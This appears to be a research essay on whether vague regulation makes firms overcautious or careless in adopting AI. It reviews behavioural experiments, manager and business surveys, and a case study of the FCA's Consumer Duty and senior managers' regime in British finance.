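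Together, the experiments suggest that people mostly become less careful when a situation is ambiguous and nobody will punish them. Penalties can make people more cautious, as they did for some drivers and for Hoeppner and Lyhs's participants when the threshold varied a little. But this caution depends on how much doubt there is and how likely people think punishment is, and researchers have found it under opposite conditions.

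### Does more detail help?

Detailed instructions might help people who want to do a good job but don't know how, as well as removing an excuse for people who want to break the rules. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked participants to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were specific or general, whether anyone monitored the work, and whether the instructions appealed to good faith. Combining these conditions gave eight groups, a 2 by 2 by 2 design.

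The researchers expected that specific instructions with monitoring would make people comply but harm their performance and trust, while specific instructions with an appeal to good faith would give people both a clear goal and a feeling of commitment. Specific instructions led to better editing than vague ones. Editing and checking an AI system's output are both tasks where people need to be told what counts as good work. An employee told only to keep "adequate oversight" of a chatbot may mean well but read the wrong conversations.

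*Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025) reports that legal wording also affects what people believe others approve of, most strongly when the right conduct is unclear. The effect shrinks when people have more information relevant to judging the conduct. If this carries over to AI, clear rules would influence opinion most while the technology is still unfamiliar.

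### Do people move further apart?

Most of these studies report averages, but results from the traffic light game also separate people who run the red light, people who move on yellow and people who wait for green. In the American version, about four in ten ran the red light with or without a yellow one. Adding the yellow light led about a fifth of players to move on yellow instead of waiting for green, which slightly narrowed the differences between people.

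Among the Dutch pupils, the share who waited for green fell from 41% to 27%, and the share who ran the red light fell from 59% to about 53%. The 20% who moved on yellow came from both groups. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that ambiguity leads some people to bend a rule they would otherwise have broken outright. A vague standard could have the same effect on AI adopters if it led the boldest ones to comply partly instead of not at all. Adopters would then move toward the middle rather than split into overcautious and reckless groups, but fewer would do what the rule required.

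Each pupil played both versions, and individuals changed in both directions. Forty-nine pupils, about 8%, broke the rule under the plain light and followed it under the yellow one. The overall figures imply that roughly 140 did the reverse and the rest did not change. Some of the 49 may have become more careful because they were unsure, which the researchers had thought possible for younger pupils. But everyone played the plain version first, so some may have changed their minds for other reasons. Hoyer and colleagues left the 49 out when they sorted pupils into types.

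Hoeppner and Lyhs's erratic choices are better evidence for a wider spread, since their participants could err on either side. Whether they also support a split between overcautious and reckless adopters depends on whether each person was consistently timid or bold. If the same people were timid in one round and bold in the next, any single round would still show a wide spread. The difference matters to regulators because guidance aimed at reckless firms does little good if different firms are reckless next month.

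Calford and DeAngelo face a similar problem with the drivers who avoided uncertainty when monitoring was high and sought it when monitoring was low. They suggest that people may differ in their attitudes to uncertainty, or that some individuals may change theirs with the level of monitoring. Only the first explanation would make two adopters respond differently to the same regulator.

The evidence is clearer on what people believe about the law. In *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, Belitz, Engert and Michl start from the idea that judges and lawyers both make random errors about what standard applies. Lawyers predicting a court's decision have little to go on except their own reading of the case, so their predictions should vary widely, and each should be close to the lawyer's own view of the answer. The researchers asked 215 law students about four cases, and the results largely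 fit this account. Belitz and colleagues think that assuming others will agree with you, which psychologists usually call a bias, is a reasonable response here to knowing little.

Two lenders could therefore ask careful, competent lawyers the same question about an AI system and get very different estimates of the legal risk. The lenders might still act the same way, because a cautious board can ignore an optimistic opinion.

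Some evidence suggests that people fall back on their own preferences when they can't tell what the law will do. In *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) asked a representative panel of Israelis how they would take on a worker if they might gain legal benefits by not counting as the worker's employer. Uncertain benefits had less influence than certain ones on what people said they would do. The uncertainty mattered more to people with weak or moderate preferences than to those with strong ones. Participants still thought that uncertain benefits would influence other people.

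Feldman and Lifshitz count this as an advantage of vague law, because people then choose for genuine reasons instead of gaming the rules. The same effect would push managers who are keen on AI and managers who dislike it further apart, though Feldman and Lifshitz don't draw that conclusion. Their study concerns a legal benefit people might seek, not a duty they might breach, and it relies on what participants said they would do.

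The experiments give more support to the idea that vague law makes people's guesses about the law vary than to the idea that it makes some people overcautious and others reckless.

### From a traffic light to a bank

The participants in these studies were students, schoolchildren and online workers who made quick decisions, usually alone and often for less than the price of a coffee. Barnum and Nagin repeat the usual defence of online samples, that experiments on them tend to give the same results as experiments on the general population. That is reassuring about drivers, but less so about hospitals and banks, which differ from the general population in more than demographics.

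Banks and hospitals have more reasons to be cautious than any of the participants had. A player who moves on yellow can't lose a licence, a career or the trust of a regulator they will deal with again. Experiments without such losses will tend to understate overcaution, so their finding that ambiguity mostly makes people less cautious may not hold for large supervised firms.

The experiments also don't involve patients or customers. Molleman and colleagues note that breaking their rule hurt nobody and nobody was watching, and they expect people to exploit ambiguity less when they are observed or when others might suffer. A doctor using an AI tool on a real patient may take more care than a participant guiding a circle across a screen. But people who don't check an AI summary often don't see the harm that results, which makes the doctor's situation more like the participant's.

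Unlike the participants, organisations can pay for advice, ask the regulator or wait for an answer, and their committees can overrule an individual who is tempted by a convenient reading of the rule. This does not guarantee better judgement, but it means that a firm's official decision to adopt AI has little in common with a choice made in twelve seconds.

The experiments more closely match the choices of individual staff. A bank employee with a long queue of letters and an instruction to use AI "appropriately" can make a small gain under a rule open to interpretation, with hardly any chance of being caught. The player at the yellow light is in a similar position, so the experimental results are most likely to apply here. They may predict shadow use (staff using AI tools without their employer's approval or knowledge) better than they predict what a board will approve.

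## What do surveys show about firms adopting AI under unclear law?

Managers who choose their company's AI systems are a better guide to what boards will do than people playing a traffic light game. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised experiment on 1,245 American managers from health care, transport and retail firms with at least 50 employees. They asked each manager how many business processes the firm would use AI for in the following year, with answers up to "ten or more". The average was 3.4.

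Before answering, all respondents read a short text. The control group's text covered strategy, bias, safety and privacy but did not mention the law. Each of the other four groups made up about a fifth of the sample and read about one kind of law.

| What the managers read about | Planned uses of AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general bill that would make firms disclose their AI systems and the effects on safety, bias and privacy | Lower by 0.55, or about 16% |
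| The agency that supervises their industry, and its approach to AI | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| Laws that already applied to them, such as liability for negligence and bans on discrimination | Lower by more than for the general bill, though the difference between the two could be chance |
| California's new data privacy law | Lower, but significant only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms |

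The reminder of existing law matters most because the duty to avoid negligent use of AI is a vague standard that already bound all these managers. Lee and colleagues think the managers cut their plans because they were unsure how old law applied to new technology. But a reminder that someone might sue would put people off even if the law were clear. The experiment compares managers who had just thought about the law with managers who hadn't, not managers given clear and vague versions of the same duty.

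Lee and colleagues suggest that regulation aimed at one industry seems less burdensome to managers than a general law, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the agency texts also differed in strictness. Transport managers read that their agency wanted to remove barriers and preferred voluntary guidance, while health care managers read that theirs would examine AI products before firms could sell them. None of the four texts significantly changed how many uses of AI the transport managers planned. In retail, all four cut planned uses by 23% to 28%, so the agency text reduced them about as much as the general bill did.

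Nearly all the results point towards caution. Every text made managers more concerned about safety, and the fall in planned uses came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million. But managers who read about the general bill also moved about 3 percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, mostly from staff training and ready-made systems. That could make AI use riskier, because employees with less training may not be able to tell when the system is wrong, although nobody followed these firms to find out.

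Lee and colleagues report average effects, but a split between overcaution and reckless uptake would appear in the spread of answers, with more managers at zero and more at ten. With roughly 250 managers in each group, an inexpensive reanalysis of the old data could detect a widening of about a fifth, assuming the answers roughly follow a bell curve.

The experiment is also old, and it measured intentions and not behaviour, as the researchers stress in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, Brookings' summary of the version published in 2022. In 2018 fewer than 6% of American firms used AI, according to a survey listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 69% among the firms of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The two surveys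 sampled different firms, but the managers in the 2019 experiment were mostly imagining a use of AI that is now common.

### Does legal doubt still hold firms back?

The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, surveys 157,000 enterprises about their use of AI and their reasons for not using it. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, combined the answers for 24 industries in 15 countries from 2021 to 2025. They grouped the reasons into cost, "mismatch" and "personal concerns". Mismatch means that a firm lacks the data, skills or compatible equipment, or sees no use for AI. Personal concerns are legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy.

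The main measure is the share of firms using at least three types of AI, which rose from about 3% to about 15%. In 2021–2024, this share was lower in industries where more firms reported legal, ethical and privacy worries, while mismatch made no detectable difference. In 2025, mismatch had a strong negative link with use, and the link with legal, ethical and privacy worries had disappeared, even though more firms complained of legal uncertainty than in 2021.

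Cette and colleagues read this as a natural progression, in which firms first worry about whether they are allowed to use a new technology and later about whether they are able to. If that is right, unclear law once slowed adoption but mostly no longer does. This reading calls for caution because worries about legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy rise and fall together so closely that the analysis can't isolate the legal one. The survey question also covers only reasons for not using AI, so it doesn't count the legal doubts of firms that adopt anyway.

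The UK government's *AI Barometer Part 2*, a 2021 survey, fits that second reason. It describes firms in the early stages of adoption as unsure what the technology was worth, and firms further along as more burdened by the cost of interpreting regulation and legal responsibilities. Many legal questions only come up once a firm has a particular system and customer in mind.

The Eurostat figures also show that AI use varies widely between countries under the same law. In 2025 more than 20% of firms in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland used at least three types of AI, against less than 10% in Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Italy and France, though all nine countries are subject to the EU's AI Act. National regulators may interpret the Act differently, but Cette and colleagues found that training and management explain part of the gap, and both would matter even if the law were clear.

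Unclear law ranks well down the list of obstacles to AI adoption in British government surveys. For *AI Adoption Research*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) paid for 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses in early 2025. The most common barriers were seeing no need for AI (71%) and lacking the skills (60%), according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). Of the firms that had already named unclear regulation as a barrier, 72% called it significant, according to the same summary. The equivalent shares were 76% for cost and 80% for ethical concerns.

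Another study for the British government, which also covered environmental technologies, distinguishes vague law from strict law, as few surveys do. Business leaders feared breaking the law by accident, and very few complained of too much regulation, according to MLex's *AI use by UK companies delayed by lack of regulatory clarity* (2025). *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reports that firms are unsure about their duties and liability, and that generative tools help legal and compliance teams least.

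### Who paid, and what they asked

The most quotable figures come from companies that sell AI or legal advice. ITPro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race* reports a survey of chief executives by Dataiku, an AI software company. Legal IT Insider's *Dentons report* covers a survey by the law firm Dentons, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026) covers one by the employment law firm Littler. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson surveyed its own clients for *Emerging Tech, Escalating Risks*.

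| Who paid | Who answered | What they said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku | Chief executives in several countries, 2025 | Over a third had AI projects delayed by regulatory uncertainty; 32% had cancelled or abandoned projects | ITPro |
| Dentons | 450 leaders in Britain, Ireland and the Middle East | 69% were delaying AI investment decisions because they expected more regulation | Legal IT Insider |
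| Littler | 300 American business leaders, 2026 | 84% expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42% a year earlier | Bloomberg Law |
| Womble Bond Dickinson | Its clients, 2026 | 42% had not changed their AI plans; 33% were unsure how federal policy would affect them | Womble Bond Dickinson |

The surveys use "regulatory uncertainty" to describe law that is vague, about to change or simply demanding. In Dentons' survey, 69% were waiting for more regulation. This is the wait-and-see behaviour that Stokey modelled, but they might have waited just as long for a very precise law.

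In Dataiku's survey, four in ten French chief executives and a third of German ones had cancelled an AI project because of regulatory uncertainty, compared with one in five in Britain. Britain's financial regulator refuses to write AI-specific rules, while the EU has a long and detailed statute. Dataiku's chief executive credits Britain with giving firms more clarity, but a colleague also points to the EU's heavier restrictions, and in early 2025 the EU was still redrafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The comparison can't show whether strict, changing or vague rules stopped the projects, because it doesn't separate their effects. It suggests, though, that an outcome-based regime without AI-specific rules need not produce more cancellations than a detailed one.

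These are also stated reasons, and regulation is a convenient one to give when a chatbot didn't work.

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review of academic studies for the American think tank the Brookings Institution, found mixed evidence on whether regulation itself slows innovation. It found more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation does, especially in small firms. Its most useful example is a study of medical devices in the United States. The first device in a new category spent about a third longer in the approval process than later ones, and the delay shrank when the regulator issued objective guidance. The study could compare delays with and without guidance, which a survey of executives cannot do. But it concerns manufacturers waiting for permission, and the rest of the review draws mainly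 on privacy law, nanomedicine, monetary policy and other fields outside AI adoption. The review is good evidence that unclear law delays investment, but it has little bearing on whether unclear law also makes some firms careless.

### Firms that went ahead

There is plenty of evidence for reckless uptake, but most of it is poor. Only 13% of companies have a formal AI governance framework, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The finding that 69% of firms use AI comes from a different set of companies, so the two figures together don't show that most users have no controls. A small firm may also be careful without a framework if its owner reads everything the system writes.

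Two vendor surveys in EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) appear to show both reckless uptake and overcaution. In IBM's, 77% of technology executives said adoption had outpaced governance. In one by OneTrust, which sells compliance software, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* (2026) describes a third, which HFS Research ran with the cloud company Rackspace. Questions that 96% of respondents answer the same way can't separate careful firms from careless ones.

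EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026. Three-quarters said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, and 48% said that AI agents were acting across their workflows. Because those shares total 123%, at least 23% of respondents must have reported both. Delays and rapid deployment therefore coexist in many companies, perhaps because a risk committee holds up one project while another department proceeds with its own. A survey that gives each company a single score would miss this overlap.

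Very little of this evidence shows that unclear law causes carelessness. Vision Compliance (2026), a consultancy, judged 78% of enterprises unprepared for the EU's AI Act and said very few organisations understand what the Act requires, but it was assessing its own clients and sells compliance services. An Austrian survey covered by Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* found that 64% of companies had done little or nothing to comply, although 73% thought their AI systems needed considerable change. Those companies seem to have known the law required something of them. The main duties were not due until August 2026, and in July the EU postponed those for high-risk AI to December 2027 or later, so companies that waited may have guessed the timetable correctly.

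Womble Bond Dickinson's survey of its clients comes closest to showing firms going ahead with AI under law they find unclear. Of the clients keeping to their AI plans, 40% cited a lack of regulatory clarity and only 20% cited fear of enforcement by states or local authorities. That is consistent with the model in which vague law and weak enforcement together lead firms to take too much risk. But keeping to a plan isn't reckless, and the firm gives no sample size. Its write-up also doesn't make clear whether clients cited the lack of clarity as a reason for carrying on or as a worry they had anyway.

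Shadow use is even harder to measure. Executives can't report what staff conceal, and purchase records don't show when an employee pastes a contract into a free chatbot at home. Anonymous surveys of employees would come closer, but knowing how many hide their use would not explain why. Staff may hide a tool because the law is vague, because their employer has banned it or because the approved one is worse. To separate these causes, a survey would have to ask employees what they believe the rules are and compare the answers across employers whose rules differ in clarity.

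### What a proper test would need

A proper test would follow the same firms over time and record both how much AI they use and how well they control it. Most existing work does not measure control. *From the firm- to the application-level* tabulates Canadian, French and American studies that measure adoption and sometimes productivity or employment, but not whether anyone checks the output.

Suppose researchers recruit 3,000 firms that are all subject to the same vague duty. For each firm they would record:

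- which tasks AI does, taken from software logs where possible;
- the share of its output that a person reads, and any testing before launch;
- how much harm a mistake could do;
- where managers think the legal line lies, and how likely they think punishment is.

Researchers would measure everything twice before the regulator clarified the duty, to tell consistently bold or timid firms from erratic ones. The regulator would then tell a randomly chosen half of the firms exactly what satisfies the duty, and tell the rest a year later. If vagueness makes some firms too cautious and others too reckless, firms in the first half that had avoided low-risk uses should begin to adopt them, and firms running risky uses unchecked should add checks. If only one of these groups changes, vagueness explains one kind of error. If neither changes even though managers now know what the duty requires, the likelier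 cause is cost, skills or weak enforcement.

In such a trial, lawyers would pass the guidance around within days, so the second group would not stay unaware of it for a year. Firms would also overstate their checks if the regulator asked about them, so someone else should collect the data, from logs rather than questionnaires.

Researchers have already developed most of the methods needed to test how unclear law affects firms' adoption of AI. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) asked 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries how many similar firms had invested in AI, then gave a random half the true figures. Firms had underestimated how many of their competitors had invested. A trial of that size could detect a change of about 7% in the spread of firms' behaviour. Beliefs about competitors also matter under vague law, because the FCA judges firms against a prudent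 firm in the same business, and a firm that misjudges its peers will misjudge that benchmark too. In *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance*, Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025) registered a trial that surveys the same managers twice, three to four weeks apart, with randomised information in the second round. Researchers could easily replace that information with a clear or a vague account of the law.

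Researchers can also study AI use without relying on what firms report. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches the dates on which listed companies first adopted OpenAI's business product to their published accounts. Companies that spent more on research per employee were more likely to adopt it, which fits Cette and colleagues' emphasis on skills. Such records track official use precisely but contain no information about safeguards.

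Repeated surveys are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Poland Insight's *EY* (2026) covers the third round of a survey by the accountancy firm EY, in which over 70% of medium and large Polish companies were acting on the AI Act, 13 percentage points more than a year before. That figure is an average, and the closeness of the deadline probably changed more over the year than the clarity of the law.

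Britain's surveys are more promising. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 16% to 32% between the first and second rounds. The second round, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), consists of 3,503 interviews and covers firms' AI use, AI policies and human oversight. Interviewing ended in April 2026, six months before the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice. If the department interviewed the same financial firms again, along with similar firms that the FCA doesn't supervise, it could compare both groups before and after the clarification. A general business survey probably contains too few lenders for this, so the department would have to recruit more, and any it added now could only describe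 from memory what they did before October.

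## Has unclear regulation split financial firms?

British finance is a good place to look for the split because the FCA relies on two broad duties, has refused to write rules for AI, and supervises firms ranging from global banks to brokers with a handful of staff. In 2025 it consulted on a scheme for testing AI, and the replies describe what was holding firms back.

### Two duties and one chatbot

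The FCA's handbook adds three obligations to the Consumer Duty's single sentence about good outcomes. A firm must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives.

Foreseeable harm is the awkward part of the duty for a lender that wants an AI system to agree repayment plans with customers in arrears. Suppose its tests show that the system offers an unaffordable plan to 5 customers in every 100, while its staff do so to 8 in every 100. Over 10,000 customers, the system would make 500 bad plans and the staff 800. The lender can foresee the 500 because it has measured the error rate. The duty could be read as forbidding those plans, or as favouring the system because it makes 300 fewer. Which reading applies may also depend on who receives the bad plans. If the system does worse than staff with seriously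 ill customers, using it would reduce bad plans overall but increase them for the lender's most vulnerable customers.

Firms have asked the regulator much the same question. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), they asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or they need 95%, and whether a system that does as well as a person is ready to launch or has to do much better.

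In its bulletin *Consumer Duty Update*, the FCA tells firms to find their own approach to the duty, based on their size, activities and resources. A small broker and a large bank may therefore lawfully check the same system in different ways.

The other duty falls on individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager in a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities, and the FCA can fine or ban a manager personally. Addleshaw Goddard explains that managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure their part of the business has effective controls and meets regulatory requirements. Where the Consumer Duty applies, they must also personally act to deliver good outcomes. Managers have to meet these requirements without a list of reasonable steps or a definition of good outcomes.

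Addleshaw Goddard points out that several managers may be involved with one AI system. At the lender, the head of collections would use it, the chief operating officer would run it, and the chief risk officer would have approved it. Whichever of them is responsible has to decide what to do about a system that nobody in the firm built. It might be enough to read the supplier's test results, repeat the tests in-house, read 200 conversations a week, or be able to switch the system off within an hour, but the duty doesn't mention any of these.

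The manager of an ordinary call centre has much less doubt about what the same wording requires, because firms have trained, recorded and disciplined call handlers for decades and the FCA has had plenty of time to object.

### Pilots that stall

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal for AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. Many firms said their pilots worked technically but went no further, citing regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills, among other reasons. Some respondents said that without clear direction firms "err on the side of caution" or leave the decision to internal committees, which can lead to too much attention to the worst case. A few said the ambiguity of "reasonable steps" slows approval and makes managers fear personal repercussions, particularly with more advanced models.

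The clearest description of overcaution is an anecdote from one firm, where people expect an AI system to be perfect or nearly so, even when it would already do better than a human. In the lender's case, that would mean rejecting the system because it makes 500 bad plans and keeping the staff who make 800. A manager could have a selfish reason to prefer this. The FCA has long known that call handlers make mistakes, so it is unlikely to ask why the manager allowed the 800, but the 500 would result from the manager's own decision to use the system.

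The 67 responses show that the fear is real, but they can't show how common it is. Only 15 came from firms that the FCA regulates. The other 52 came from consultancies, AI companies, universities, trade associations and others, some of which sell the kind of help a worried bank would buy. All the respondents were replying to an offer of regulatory support, which gave them a reason to dwell on regulatory doubt. A firm that had launched a chatbot without worrying about regulation had little reason to respond. The FCA also summarised most views with phrases such as "some respondents" and gave no counts.

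Respondents also blamed many factors other than the law. The table sorts their complaints by a rough judgement of whether each would persist if the FCA issued precise rules.

| What respondents reported | Would precise rules remove it? |
|---|---|
| Firms don't know what level of accuracy is good enough | Yes, if the rules gave a figure for each use |
| Managers don't know what counts as "reasonable steps" | Yes, although they would still fear the penalty |
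| Nobody is clearly responsible for a model after launch | Partly; a rule could name a job, but the firm would still have to organise the work |
| AI models often can't explain their decisions | No |
| Older IT systems don't work well with AI | No |
| Tests are expensive and hard to repeat | No |
| Senior leaders take a long time to trust AI | Probably not |

Respondents found the law hardest to apply in credit decisions, financial advice and fraud detection. Some caution is sensible there, because a small deviation in a model can cause a customer to lose money or access to a service. A stalled pilot is a case of overcaution only if the system was good, and respondents disagreed about whether firms can test the more capable models well enough to know.

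### More than three-quarters of firms

While those pilots were stalling, most of the industry was adopting AI. By December 2025, BCLP described cautious pilots as having turned into widespread deployment. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January after an inquiry of nearly a year, reported that more than 75% of British financial firms were using AI.

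According to the law firm HFW, the committee's MPs concluded that the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach exposes consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that they asked the FCA to issue its guidance on consumer protection and AI by the end of the year, and to say how well senior managers should understand the technology. They also called for stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, and for the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers as critical suppliers. The committee can't compel any of this, and HFW thinks the committee's conclusion is partly at odds with the views of other industry bodies.

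The committee wanted clearer guidance because it worried that AI was already exposing customers to harm, while the FCA's respondents wanted it because they felt held back. This disagreement could arise because firms really are split, or because the committee and the respondents had different uses of AI in mind.

The second possibility is easy to overlook because uptake figures count a bank that uses AI to sort its post the same as one that lets AI refuse loans. Suppose ten banks all use AI to summarise internal documents, and all have shelved a chatbot for customers in arrears. A survey would put uptake at 100% and the FCA would receive ten complaints about stalled pilots, even though the banks were all behaving identically. The 75% figure shows that vague law has not kept AI out of British finance, but it can't show whether firms are careless, which depends on what they use AI for and how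 well they check the results.

### Signs of weak control

The evidence of poor checking is thinner. Law360 reported AI failings at 200 or more companies, far more than the number of firms that responded to the consultation, but the count doesn't show how serious the failings were or whether the companies misunderstood their duties or ignored them.

The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026), *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, published in October in the trade magazine Insurance Post. The responses from 2025 help to explain how this happens. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose how their algorithms work, known biases in the training data, or the margins of error. Software that a firm already owns may also contain large models that the supplier keeps updating without the firm noticing. A lender that tested its collections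 software in March could be running a different model in June without knowing it.

Respondents asked the FCA how much transparency it required in such cases. Some said that in the meantime firms tend to rely only on models they built themselves, because they can inspect those.

This is the closest the British evidence comes to showing a split. It is unclear how much firms must know about a model that someone else built. Some respond by refusing outside models, presumably including good ones, while others run outside models that they can't inspect. But these may be the same firms. A bank could ban outside chatbots while software it bought years ago gains AI features in an update.

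Vague law also explains only part of this, because clearer duties on banks would not bind their unregulated technology suppliers. If the FCA required every firm to know its supplier's error rate, the careless firms would still need suppliers to disclose it. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the FCA that its members needed clarity most where supply chains were complex and technology providers were unregulated.

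### A year of clarification

TheCityUK's members asked the FCA to explain how the two duties apply to particular uses of AI. During 2026 the FCA published a good deal on AI but did not change either duty.

Some firms had argued that it is unfair to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reported in April that the regulator thinks it reasonable to expect senior managers to have that understanding. Managers therefore can't use a lack of understanding as an excuse, but the regulator's answer doesn't specify how much they have to know. A cautious manager could respond by refusing to approve any system that needs a specialist to explain it.

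According to the trade publication FOW (2026), the FCA repeated in June that it would write no new rules for AI and would share examples of good and poor practice, as it does in other areas of supervision. Later that month, Rathi (2026) repeated in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that AI is changing faster than traditional regulation.

The Mills Review came out in July. The FCA's board had commissioned it from Sheldon Mills, one of the FCA's executive directors, and it drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups, evidence from firms and comparisons with other countries. The FCA's page presenting the review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), lists seven recommendations, including expanding the AI Lab, using AI agents to supervise firms, and adapting the boundary between activities that do and don't need the FCA's permission. The phrases "reasonable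 steps" and "good outcomes" don't appear in any of the seven headings. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman told clients that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime would stay unchanged, though it expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

The review does change the question managers have to answer. According to the law firm TLT's summary, it describes five roles for people as AI does more of the work. At first a person uses AI as a tool, later the AI compares options and recommends one, and eventually people only set boundaries, give permissions and oversee the results. At the lender, a manager whose staff approve every repayment plan can cite those approvals as a reasonable step. Once nobody approves individual plans, the manager has to rely on other evidence, such as a cap on monthly repayments or the number of customers who later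 miss one. Firms therefore have to find out again at each stage what satisfies the FCA.

TLT advised firms not to slow down, and to build accountability in from the start. Both TLT and the law firm Ropes & Gray expected the autumn examples to set clearer benchmarks. Ropes & Gray called the FCA's response to AI incremental and said the regulator was collecting examples from firms through an online survey.

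The FCA published the examples on 19 October, drawing on its contact with industry, its supervision and its AI Lab. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running when something fails. In an analysis carried by LawFuel, Latham & Watkins told firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove they meet the FCA's expectations.

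Reactions differed. Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* quotes Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, who took the examples mainly as a warning and said that firms need different controls for different uses. A month later Rundle (2026), a partner at BCLP, complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the findings shed little light on what the FCA expects. He also saw a gap in the accountability of senior managers.

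Some scepticism about lawyers' complaints is fair, but even well-written FCA examples can leave firms unsure how much is enough. Suppose the FCA praised a lender whose staff read 20% of an AI system's conversations and criticised one whose staff read none. A lender that could afford to read only 5% would know that the minimum lay somewhere between 0% and 20%, which is an improvement, but not whether 5% was enough. It could be sure of complying only by copying the lender that the FCA praised.

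On 24 November, five weeks after the examples, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI agents, systems that act for a customer or firm with little supervision. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the demand that firms communicate transparently, which is another standard whose content depends on later judgement.

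### Half-clear law and two lenders

Even if the examples narrowed the doubt without ending it, firms' behaviour might not converge, as the two made-up lenders from the economic model illustrate. As before, both start with some doubt about the line (s = 1), and the first lender is certain to be pursued while the second has a 40% chance. Suppose the examples halve their doubt, so that s falls to 0.5, and closer supervision raises the second lender's chance of being pursued to 70%. The table shows the level of risk each lender would choose.

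| What changes | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 6.45 |
| Only the examples | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Only the supervision | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Both | 4.5 | 4.6 |

With the examples alone, the lenders move further apart. The second lender is now almost certainly over the line, so a small retreat is hardly worth making. Retreating all the way to 5 would give it an expected payoff of about 70, less than the 71.4 it gets by ignoring the line. The first lender becomes a little more careful, because each step back now reduces its chance of liability by more.

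Closer supervision makes the two lenders' controls more alike even without the examples. These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the illustration, and both lenders would move to 5 if they knew exactly where the line was. Still, if British lenders' controls become more alike in 2027, the closer supervision that Latham & Watkins expects could be the whole explanation.

### What American banks must explain

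Precise legal requirements can also stop firms from using AI. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the Act's regulation, saying that the applicant failed to reach the required credit score isn't enough. A lender therefore knows that it can't rely on an AI system to turn people down if the system can't produce real reasons. An outsider might mistake the lender's compliance with this clear rule for overcaution under vague law.

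American banks have had something closer to the British approach on testing. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, test them before and during use, and have people who didn't build a model challenge it. The guidance left banks and their examiners to judge how much testing was enough. British regulators have their own supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, and Addleshaw Goddard lists it among the existing frameworks that the regulators think can already cover AI.

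A researcher could test whether vagueness causes the split by comparing the two American requirements. The same bank faces a precise duty when it uses AI to refuse a loan and a much looser one when it tests the model behind the decision. If vagueness is the cause, banks of similar size should differ more in how they test their models than in how they explain refusals.

### Is there a split?

The British evidence can't establish that unclear regulation has split financial firms into the overcautious and the careless. Vague duties do seem to make some firms too cautious, since managers' fear centres on a particular phrase, "reasonable steps", and a regulator could settle the doubt about accuracy by choosing a figure. The case that vague duties make other firms careless rests mainly on the 200 firms and the warning about suppliers, and neither links the failings to vagueness. Poor skills, secretive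 suppliers and a low chance of getting caught would produce the same failings under a precise rule.

The divide is more between uses of AI than between firms. Adoption is widespread, but respondents described hesitation in sensitive areas that affect customers directly. Some of this pattern would appear even if the law were perfectly clear, because a well-run industry takes more care where mistakes do more harm.

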